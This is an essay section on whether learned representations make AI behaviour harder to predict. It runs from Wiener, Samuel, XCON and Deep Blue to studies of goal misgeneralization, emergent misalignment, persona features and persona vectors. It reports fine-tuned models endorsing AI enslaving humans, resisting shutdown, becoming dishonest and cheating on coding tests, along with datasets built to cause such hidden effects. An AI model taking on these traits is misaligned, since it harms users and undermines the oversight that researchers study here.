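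*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides further evidence that the content of a model's representations is familiar to us. Zhao and Zhong trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models with favourite colours, cities and animals, then measured how much each student's preferences changed for every item in the same category. In 75.3% of cases, some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite did. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In all 30 conditions tested, these side effects were concentrated among colours of similar hue, cities in the same region and related animals. So even when a preference is passed on through numbers that mean nothing to us, it tends to spread to items that people also consider similar.

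### Translating activations into words

Researchers have begun to translate activations directly into language, which could reduce their dependence on labels chosen in advance. Pierucci and colleagues discuss two methods. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a plain-language description, then rebuilds the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description has kept most of the information. The Jacobian lens finds patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed it, call the set of patterns it can put into words "J-space".

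An advantage of the autoencoder is that its failures are measurable, because whatever it can't rebuild is information the description left out. But the missing part could be noise, fine detail that would take too many words, or a distinction with no human equivalent, and the score doesn't show which.

A high score is not conclusive either, because the system that rebuilds the vector may not read the description as a person would. Subliminal learning shows that text can carry information that a model picks up but people don't. An autoencoder could in principle produce such text, for example by using "feline" in some descriptions and "cat" in others to record something unrelated to cats. To check for this, someone could reword the descriptions without changing their ordinary meaning. If the rebuilt vectors became much less accurate, some of the information was in the choice of words rather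 than in what they mean to us.

The Jacobian lens is designed to cover only activity that could influence what the model says. A model may also use states that shape its calculations without making any particular word more likely, and the lens would miss these. A list of words can be a poor description even of a state that the lens does cover. In Othello-GPT, a list of the moves that a state makes more likely would not by itself show that the state stands for an opponent's disc.

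Pierucci and colleagues think some distinctions might resist any such method, even if a model tried to report everything about them. They may be right, but a failed translation would not prove it, because people might still be able to learn from examples a distinction that neither method can put into words. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas without a description, by studying positions and moves until they could find similar moves themselves.

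## Does self-built meaning make behaviour harder to predict?

We might expect a network's behaviour to be harder to predict when it relies on distinctions that nobody has put into words. Unlike the builders of an expert system, who knew what its symbols meant, the builders of a neural network usually don't know what its states mean. Versions of this argument are much older than language models. To test it, we have to separate three ways of predicting behaviour, because not all of them depend on meaning.

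### Three ways to predict a checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explains how machines of this kind work. The programmer chooses the factors that matter in a position, such as how many pieces each side has lost and how freely the rest can move, and gives each factor a weight. The machine then scores every legal move as

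score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where the f's are the factors and the w's are the weights, and plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing, goes back over past games, and looks for the weights that best separate the games it won from the ones it didn't.

Predicting a program's behaviour from its design starts with what its builders wrote or intended. Samuel could be confident that his program would make only legal moves and would never take account of a factor he had left out, such as an opponent's habit of rushing.

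To predict from content, we start with what the program's own states represent. Suppose the weight is 10 for pieces and 1 for mobility. One move wins a piece but loses two points of mobility, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8. Another wins no piece but gains three points of mobility, so it scores 3, and the program takes the piece. If learning then raises the weight for mobility to 4, the scores become 2 and 12, and the program leaves the piece alone. Someone who knew only the original weights would predict the wrong move, while someone who knew that the second weight stood for mobility and had risen to 4 could predict the right one by looking at the board.

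One way to predict a machine's behaviour is to extrapolate from its measured past performance. Wiener reports that the checkers machines could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but were clumsy at finishing off a game. A regular opponent could therefore expect a machine to play well in the middle of a game and worse at the end, without knowing anything about its factors or weights. Wiener attributes the clumsiness to the machines' using the same strategy throughout, although counting pieces matters less once the board is nearly empty. If a programmer added separate weights for the ending, the opponent's forecast would immediately be out of date.

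Samuel's program is also a reason to be cautious about the argument that follows, because it could outplay the people who wrote it without building any new meanings. People chose what every factor stood for, and learning changed only how much each one counted.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, used the checkers machines to argue against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought that the makers of learning machines already no longer had complete control of them, because the machines found tactics that nobody had foreseen and even worked out the details of their own strategy.

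Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then it may be too late to prevent damage. Wiener compared us to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to what he sees.

Wiener's article describes a second danger, which can arise even when a machine is entirely predictable. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. The factory doesn't have to learn anything, and anyone who read its program could have predicted what it would do, but the owner was mistaken about what he wanted.

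Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. The full sentence, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

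Another possibility is that a machine's behaviour follows from what people put in, but they cannot foresee it. Euclid, for example, did not know every theorem that follows from his few axioms. Samuel may have been right about where a machine's intentions come from, but his reply does not show that its makers can foresee what it will do.

Turing had explained the difference ten years earlier. He was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer could do only what we know how to order it to do. One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it carelessly. He thought the objection assumed that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its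 consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

These were modest surprises, since Turing could have avoided many of them by taking more care. He expected learning machines to be different, in that their teachers would often know very little about what was going on inside them. He thought the teachers might still be able to predict the machines' behaviour to some extent, as a schoolteacher can with a pupil.

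Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's, because computers had contributed so much to human progress. That was a fair point about how things had turned out by then, but it does not bear on whether makers can foresee what their machines will do. More recently, Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credited Wiener with clearly stating a problem they considered unsolved. They described it as the unpredictable and perhaps irreversible result of deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

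### Who is responsible for the elevator?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias draws a moral conclusion from the same difficulty. He argues that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing what it will do. The manufacturer normally passes this control to the user through the operating manual. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

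Matthias thinks machines that keep learning after they leave the factory fit neither case. He imagines an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. The passenger did nothing wrong either. Matthias concludes that nobody is properly responsible for what a machine does when nobody can foresee it.

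He contrasts such machines with expert systems, which store knowledge in explicit symbols that people can inspect and correct. He called neural networks black boxes because we can test how they behave but cannot look at the information inside them or find out what is missing from it. This was a reasonable description in 2004, but it is no longer true of every network. Researchers have found and changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, although they are far from being able to read everything in a large model.

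His examples also show that a maker can foresee a lot without foreseeing particular events. Matthias grants that mathematicians might prove that the elevator's average waiting time will eventually reach its minimum. In another example, the designers of a network that detects lung cancer cells made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. They knew that some healthy patients would get false alarms, though nobody could predict which ones. A company can be responsible for selling a product with a known failure rate, as Matthias partly concedes in a footnote about elevators whose makers do not warn buyers of the dangers.

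Matthias's example of a Mars rover raises a different problem. The rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to estimate how hard new ground will be to cross, but it later drives into a hole. The programmers knew what these records stood for because they had decided it themselves, but they did not know what the rover would encounter on Mars.

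### The argument, step by step

We can now state the argument that learned meaning makes behaviour harder to predict:

1. People who build a program out of symbols predict its behaviour by knowing what the symbols mean.
2. In a learned system, the builders did not assign meanings to the internal states.
3. So the builders of a learned system cannot predict its behaviour by knowing what its states mean.
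4. So its behaviour is harder to predict.

The first two steps are premises, and the other two are supposed to follow from them. All four contain some truth, but each claims more than the evidence supports.

### Knowing every rule is not enough

XCON is a good test of the first premise, because people wrote its rules in terms they understood and a company depended on the results. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using it in 1980 for orders of its VAX computers, which customers had previously had to specify down to individual cables. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, which gave people a strong basis for predicting whether it would get the next order right.

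The engineers who maintained the program had a harder time. According to Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new programming language, RIME, for its successor. DEC kept bringing out new products, so many rules would have had to change however well the engineers understood them. But to change a rule safely, an engineer has to foresee how it will affect the others, and 6,200 rules make more than 19 million pairs.

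Knowing what each rule means does not solve this problem. When an order satisfies several rules at once, the engine has to choose which to apply first, and in many systems it uses general criteria that are not in the rules. Adding a rule can therefore change when or whether an old one takes effect, even though the old rule's meaning stays the same.

Rules that are each correct on their own can also do harm together. Researchers found that almost all the rule bases they studied with uncertain rules like MYCIN's were what they called "sociopathic". Experts judged every rule correct, but the program would have done better with some of the rules removed, no matter how much computing power it had. For example, suppose two rules each give *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4, one because the patient takes a certain drug and the other because of a laboratory result that the drug causes. A physician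 who checked the rules one at a time would approve both, but MYCIN's formula would combine them into 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, even though the second rule adds no new evidence.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, raises the same problem without thousands of rules to maintain. Lyre (2020), in *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a classic symbolic system that did not learn. It evaluated positions by principles that its builders had worked out with the help of grandmasters. The builders knew what those principles meant, but they could not predict its moves. It examined more than 100 million positions a second on average, or about 18 billion in three minutes, which would take a person about 570 years at one position a second without stopping.

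Deep Blue's builders also could not have reliably predicted its moves by intuition, because anyone who could do that could have played as well as Deep Blue, and the builders were not strong enough to beat Kasparov. Kasparov misjudged it too. In the second game of the match, he expected it to take pawns when it had the chance, as computers usually did. It instead made quiet moves that shut down his attack, and he suspected that a person had helped it.

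Nineteen years later, a learning system surprised the experts in much the same way. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move went against an ancient principle of Go and turned out to be crucial to its win. Lyre treats AlphaGo's ability to learn for itself as a fundamental difference from Deep Blue. That is right about how the two machines came to play well, but it does not mean that AlphaGo's moves were harder to predict. Both machines' individual moves were hard to predict because the machines played better than the people watching, but the outcome was easy to predict, since a sensible spectator would have bet on them to win.

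An essay in Creative Computing (1977) gives a more general reason why programmers can't predict an intelligent program accurately. Such a program's behaviour depends heavily on its task and on whatever clues it picks up about its progress, so the programmer would have to foresee the clues too. Matthias is right that explicit symbols are valuable when something goes wrong, but they help engineers repair a system rather than predict it. If XCON left out a cable, for example, an engineer could search for the rule responsible and correct it.

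### Who assigns the meanings?

The second premise is true of most internal states in a neural network, but builders decide much else about the network. In Othello-GPT, people decided that the output "E3" would stand for a square on the board. Builders can also build in some behaviour without knowing what any state means. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, an essay about attempts to build AI systems whose insides people can read, gives the example of convolutional networks, which are designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in a picture. An engineer can predict this before training begins.

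*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* also argues that builders may not get the meaning they assign. Programmers who want a readable model of the world might write a simulation of chemistry in which they know what every number stands for. They then use a search procedure to find a starting arrangement of simulated atoms, and rules for translating the simulation into observations, that together predict what instruments will record. The programmers expect the simulation to contain a copy of the real world, perhaps with diamonds they could point to. The search could instead arrange the simulated atoms into a computer that runs a better prediction method. The programmers could still say where every simulated atom was, but nothing in the arrangement would correspond to a diamond.

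The example is extreme, since no real computer could run such a search, but the same thing has happened on a small scale. In 1997 the inventors of the LSTM, a network with special units called memory cells for holding information over time, noticed that early in training it tended to "abuse" these cells by using them for other purposes. The cells were named for their intended use, but the network could learn to use them differently.

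Even if we accept both premises, the next step does not follow, because people can find out meanings that they did not assign. Biologists worked out that place cells in a rat's brain stand for locations, and researchers discovered that Othello-GPT distinguishes "mine" from "yours", although nobody had assigned either meaning. People can also lose track of meanings they did assign. Clancey's group had to go back to the people who wrote MYCIN to recover what its rules were for.

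### Unpredictable without meaning anything

The argument also needs its last step, from the loss of one way of predicting to behaviour that is harder to predict overall. If lack of access to meaning were the main obstacle to prediction, systems without any meaning should be easy. But some of the least predictable systems are about nothing at all. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply this rule over and over:

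xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Starting from 0.3, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who knows the starting number exactly can work out the whole series. But a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average, so an error of one part in ten billion makes the forecast worthless after thirty-odd steps. Mathematicians call this chaos. The weather behaves in a similar way, which shows that a system can be hard to predict without having meanings of its own.

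Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another. Nothing in the program had to stand for anything outside it, yet he challenged anyone to study the replies and predict what it would do with a number they had not tried. Past replies were useless for this, however many there were, but someone with the program's text could calculate every reply.

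Prediction also has a limit that more calculation cannot remove. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a tester that was always right. We could then write a program that runs the tester on the program's own text and does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The tester would be wrong about this program, so no such tester can exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

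This theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but we can still predict particular programs, as programmers do every day. It also applies to programs that people write by hand, so it gives no reason to single out learned systems. A typical language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, so we know that the computation for each token will finish.

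### Predicting by means of content

A system whose states are about things is arguably easier to predict, because we can use those states to work out what it will do. This is the opposite of what the argument so far suggests, since it has treated meaning as something that builders lose.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting a chess computer. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to work out what every component will do. From the design stance, we assume that the program works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as if it has beliefs about the position and wants to win, and work out which move would be rational. If you leave your queen where the computer can take it for nothing, you can predict that it will, without knowing anything about its circuits or program. Dennett thought that the intentional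 stance was often the only practical way to predict a good chess computer.

The intentional stance assumes that the system is rational and working properly. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose, and Kasparov is said to have concluded that it had looked very far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, later explained that a bug had made the machine choose a move at random, so there was no belief behind it. Predictions from the intentional stance can also be imprecise. We can be sure that a strong program will not throw away its queen, but when there are five good moves, we can't predict which it will choose just by assuming that it wants to win.

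Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if we can predict it reliably and in detail from the intentional stance, and that there is no further fact about whether those beliefs are intrinsic. He thought even our own states get their meaning from what natural selection designed them to do. If he is right, it would be odd to claim that having meaning makes a system unpredictable, since having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way. But this argument depends on his account of belief, so it cannot persuade someone like Searle who rejects that account.

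Shea's theory connects content to particular internal states as well as to behaviour. In his view, content explains why a system succeeds or fails, because an animal that represents its surroundings correctly tends to achieve what it is doing, and one that misrepresents them tends to fail in a way that fits the mistake. Suppose a rat's internal map contains an opening where an experimenter has just put a wall. If we know this, and know that the rat wants the food on the other side, we can predict that it will run to the wall. We could predict the same thing from its past behaviour. But if the experimenter changed the map instead of the maze, we would predict the rat's route correctly from the altered map and wrongly from its past behaviour.

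Knowing what a state represents is rarely enough to predict behaviour, because we also have to know what the system does with that state. We could use a rat's internal map to work out which routes it could take, but not which one it would choose unless we knew whether it was hungry or frightened. Similarly, we can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations and work out which moves are legal, and so which moves it will probably rank highly, but not which of ten legal moves it will rank first.

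### What survives

Two cases show that knowing what a symbol means is different from the symbol having that meaning intrinsically. Renaming MYCIN's symbols didn't change the program's behaviour or whatever meaning the symbols had of their own, but readers could no longer tell from a rule which patients it would apply to. Conversely, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two language models with identical weights, one trained and one not. On their theory, only the trained model's states can be about the world, but any method that predicts one model predicts the other equally well.

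So knowing what a system's states track and how it uses them can help us predict its behaviour, but whether its meanings are intrinsic makes no difference. This is true even where the case for intrinsic meaning is strongest. A bacterium keeps itself alive and nobody gave it its needs, but biologists can predict that it will swim towards sugar because they know what it responds to.

A weaker version of the original argument still holds. People who write a program in symbols start with some knowledge of what its parts stand for, even if that knowledge is patchy and goes out of date, while people who train a network start with almost none and have to find out by experiment. Until they do, they have to predict the network's behaviour from its design and track record. Both can work well, but a track record is least reliable when circumstances change, which is when knowing what the parts stand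 for would help most.

Their knowledge may also go out of date. Matthias's elevator kept learning in the building where it worked, so anything its makers discovered about its states in January might be wrong by March. Many neural networks keep the same weights after training, so researchers can study a fixed system. The meaning of "significance" in MYCIN also drifted, because people kept changing the rules, so the difficulty comes from continued change rather than from learning itself. Both cases raise the problem of time that Wiener described. A researcher who needs a year to work out what a state represents will be too late if the company replaces the model after six months.

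## How well has the behaviour of learned systems been predicted?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training a network to play it by rewarding the network for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the network still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

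This is a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its trainers did not intend. The researchers counted it separately from failures of capability, where the character died or got stuck. Anyone predicting from the design would have been wrong, because the reward was for the coin. The network's behaviour in training was no help either, because reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end of the level, so a forecaster needed to know which of the two the network had learned to track.

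More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the network collect coins anywhere in the level. Someone who noticed that the coin never moved in the original training levels could have foreseen trouble without looking inside the network, but could not have told from those levels alone whether the network would go for the coin or the wall.

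### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case, first seen in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

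They then asked it eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in harmful ways the developers did not want. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

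They compared the result with three other kinds of fine-tuning:

- training on similar requests answered with secure code
- training to comply with harmful requests
- training on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes

None of these made the model misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because the answers were identical and only the requests differed, so insecure code alone can't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express. Somebody who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike somebody who supplies one for a lesson. The trainers set a narrow task, but on this explanation, training strengthened something closer to "an assistant that means harm".

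The effect does not depend on the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained, and it gave misaligned answers more often than its chatbot version. This comparison is less clean than the others because the pretrained model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a partly written web application. One answer was a line of script that would display "join my cult", which is arguably both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

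The form of the question also affected how often the model gave harmful answers. They were more common when it was asked to answer in a Python template, because the questions then looked more like the training examples. Resemblance to the training examples had the same effect after training on number sequences from a model that researchers had told to be evil. Many of those sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, although *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences can make a model misaligned even when researchers remove such numbers.

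### Old bird names and poisoned fish

The same group then looked for narrow training data with other unexpected effects. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give one of 208 obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked to name a bird. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on topics other than birds. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect was much weaker in models whose weights anyone can download.

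Owain Evans, who leads the group, described further cases in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The researchers compiled 90 harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite soup and his liking for Wagner, which very few people would fit in full. After training on answers that contained these facts, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. They got a similar effect with American presidents, including early ones about whom much less has been written.

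Another dataset consisted of meat recipes, which were normal, and fish and seafood recipes, which contained a harmful ingredient. A model trained on it seemed fine in ordinary conversation. Asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Its answers to ordinary questions would have been a poor basis for predicting its answers to questions about the sea.

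The researchers chose the facts about Hitler because they suspected that a model would put them together. They based this prediction on content, reasoning about what the model already knew and which person or period its new answers would fit, and did not examine any activation vectors. These cases therefore do not show that language models are unpredictable. However, we do not know how many similar guesses failed, and published examples probably overrepresent the ones that worked.

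### Asking experts to predict the effects

Betley and colleagues wrote that their first result surprised even researchers in the field. Surprise is weak evidence, because people may remember a result as more surprising than it was, or may never have considered the question. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated searches to create small training sets that looked like ordinary data but caused one of eight behaviours unrelated to the data, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. They produced 6,575 sets, each with about 150 questions and answers. A model trained on one set of answers to everyday questions responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

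Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers a selection of 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

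Both scores are less impressive than they look. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have beaten the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave this answer often. If we count only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to produce, the experts were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Larger language models did not always predict better than smaller ones.

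These figures do not measure how well experts would predict the effects of ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with hidden effects. Such effects also occur in practice. Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made it more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after release.

Most of the effects came from the data rather than from one particular model. Ye and colleagues developed the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, but 72% of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion. So a developer could catch some side effects by training a small model first. This would work less well for effects that are hard to predict, which are the ones that most need catching. Effects carried over to all five models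 for 84% of the datasets that automated judges had predicted correctly, and for 53% of those that every judge had got wrong.

### A feature for a toxic character

The participants in that study saw only training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out what emergent misalignment had changed inside GPT-4o, and whether they could use this to detect it. They first showed that training the model on bad advice about health, car maintenance or personal finance made it broadly misaligned, as insecure code had.

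They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions, called features. Their list had 2.1 million. The procedure was as follows:

1. They gave 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and measured how much each feature's average activity had changed.
2. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most.
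3. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misaligned.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, and checked that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
5. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. They suggest that a model learns to represent many sorts of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a character that gives such advice, and the model would also take on that character's other habits.

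McDermott would have asked how much the name "toxic persona" adds. The intervention would work just as well if the feature were called G1073, but the name suggests what else to look for. When someone needed money quickly, one of the models advised robbing a bank, which we would have no reason to expect if the feature represented only bad car advice.

The increase in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one, but Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature because it increased in misaligned models. Their experiments with mixed data are a better test of prediction. When they varied the proportion of bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. But the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

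This is an early warning of what more of the same data would do, but it does not show that a model trained on 5% bad data would itself become misaligned later. Perhaps the strongest evidence came from a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet the feature was more active than before, and the model had become more deceptive on other tests.

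Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could produce it easily, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. A developer who was not looking for a particular danger would therefore have had a manageable list to read, but would still have needed to recognise which features mattered.

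### A dial for character traits

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors in 2025. The method starts from a chosen trait instead of searching for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains how to compute the vectors. Researchers use a description of a trait, such as flattery, to produce one set of answers that show the trait and another that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, like the vector for liking cats in the work on subliminal learning. Researchers can add the vector to the model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. They can also monitor the model by measuring how far its activations move in the vector's direction during training or conversation.

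In the interview with Qureshi, Evans compares such a vector to a dial, saying it lets researchers influence a behaviour without explaining everything the model represents about, say, evil. Like the labelled probes that Pierucci and colleagues criticise, the vector gives no warning of a trait that nobody has thought to name.

A vector is useful for prediction only if it keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed vectors for four traits (evil, flattering, impolite and humorous) and found them informative at different points in pretraining and after later training. The paper describes the vectors as a summary of what the model represents, not a full account of how it produces the behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied the method to many more traits in two models. The standard procedure could not extract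 some of them, but in such cases the researchers could recover a direction by borrowing a vector from a related model. They leave open whether their wider map of traits would survive fine-tuning or apply to other models.

### Predicting without naming the concept

The most direct evidence that representations can forecast emergent misalignment comes from a paper that rejects the persona explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked which questions would get the most malicious answers after fine-tuning. They used only the original model's activations. For each question x, they calculated

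distance = 1 − cos(h(x), c),

where h(x) is the model's activation vector for the question and c is the average vector for the questions in the training data. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a question that the model represents much like the training data has a distance near zero.

They applied this to 822 questions from real conversations, all of which could be answered maliciously. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data got more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that the closer of any two questions always got the more malicious answer. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer questions were not simply ones that already got more malicious answers.

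This is a real forecast, because the distances come from a model that has not yet had the training. It is less precise than one would expect from the −0.73, because Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the best layer for each combination, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The method predicts where misalignment will be strongest but does not predict whether a new dataset will cause any.

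Li and colleagues only needed to know which questions the model treated as similar, not whether the distance matched a label such as "evil" or "toxic". Representations can therefore help with prediction even when nobody has worked out what they mean. For three of the four kinds of training data, however, questions close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation. This does not explain the result for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly related.

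Li and colleagues also tested whether form matters by rewriting training data while keeping its content. One dataset contained a model's statements of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the same statement was the output of a short Python function. Training on advice and conversation rewritten as code produced much weaker misalignment, and format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

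They then looked for a single direction of misalignment shared by different models. In the model Olmo, the directions that came from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

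This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of bad data strengthens the same evil character. Wang and colleagues found one feature that increased after both bad advice and insecure code, but they studied a different model, and Li and colleagues compared the whole average change rather than a single feature. A toxic character could be a small part of that change. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of features and behaviour.

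Li and colleagues also argue against personas on the grounds that a model simply told to be evil gives malicious answers no matter how far the prompt is from any training data. This shows that fine-tuning has a different effect from an instruction, but it does not rule out a character that appears more strongly in some contexts than others, like the one that recommended crime only when somebody mentioned the sea.

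### How solid is the effect?

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions the measurements themselves. It confirms that narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment, but finds the effect brittle. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%. In the new experiments, a similar apparent recovery after a few good examples depended largely on differences in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment.

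*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model's misalignment rate depends on the judge, the score that counts as misaligned, and the questions. A loss of ability can also be mistaken for a change in behaviour. For example, a model that has become worse at medicine may give dangerous advice without malice. When the researchers measured eight behaviours separately, models with similar overall rates behaved very differently, and some with low overall rates had changed a great deal in one respect. The overall rate was still a reasonable guide to the size of the change.

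### Forecasts from past scores

We can also predict a model's behaviour from its track record, without looking at its representations. The usual record is an average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If a model gets 80% on a mathematics benchmark, we can expect about 80% on more questions of the same sort. But if we use only the average, we have to give every question the same 80% chance of being answered correctly, so we can't predict which ones the model will get wrong.

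Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, improve on this by describing questions and models on the same scales. Eighteen scales measure how much a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as length. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for an object moved without their knowledge may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigns the levels by following written instructions, and its ratings agree well with people's.

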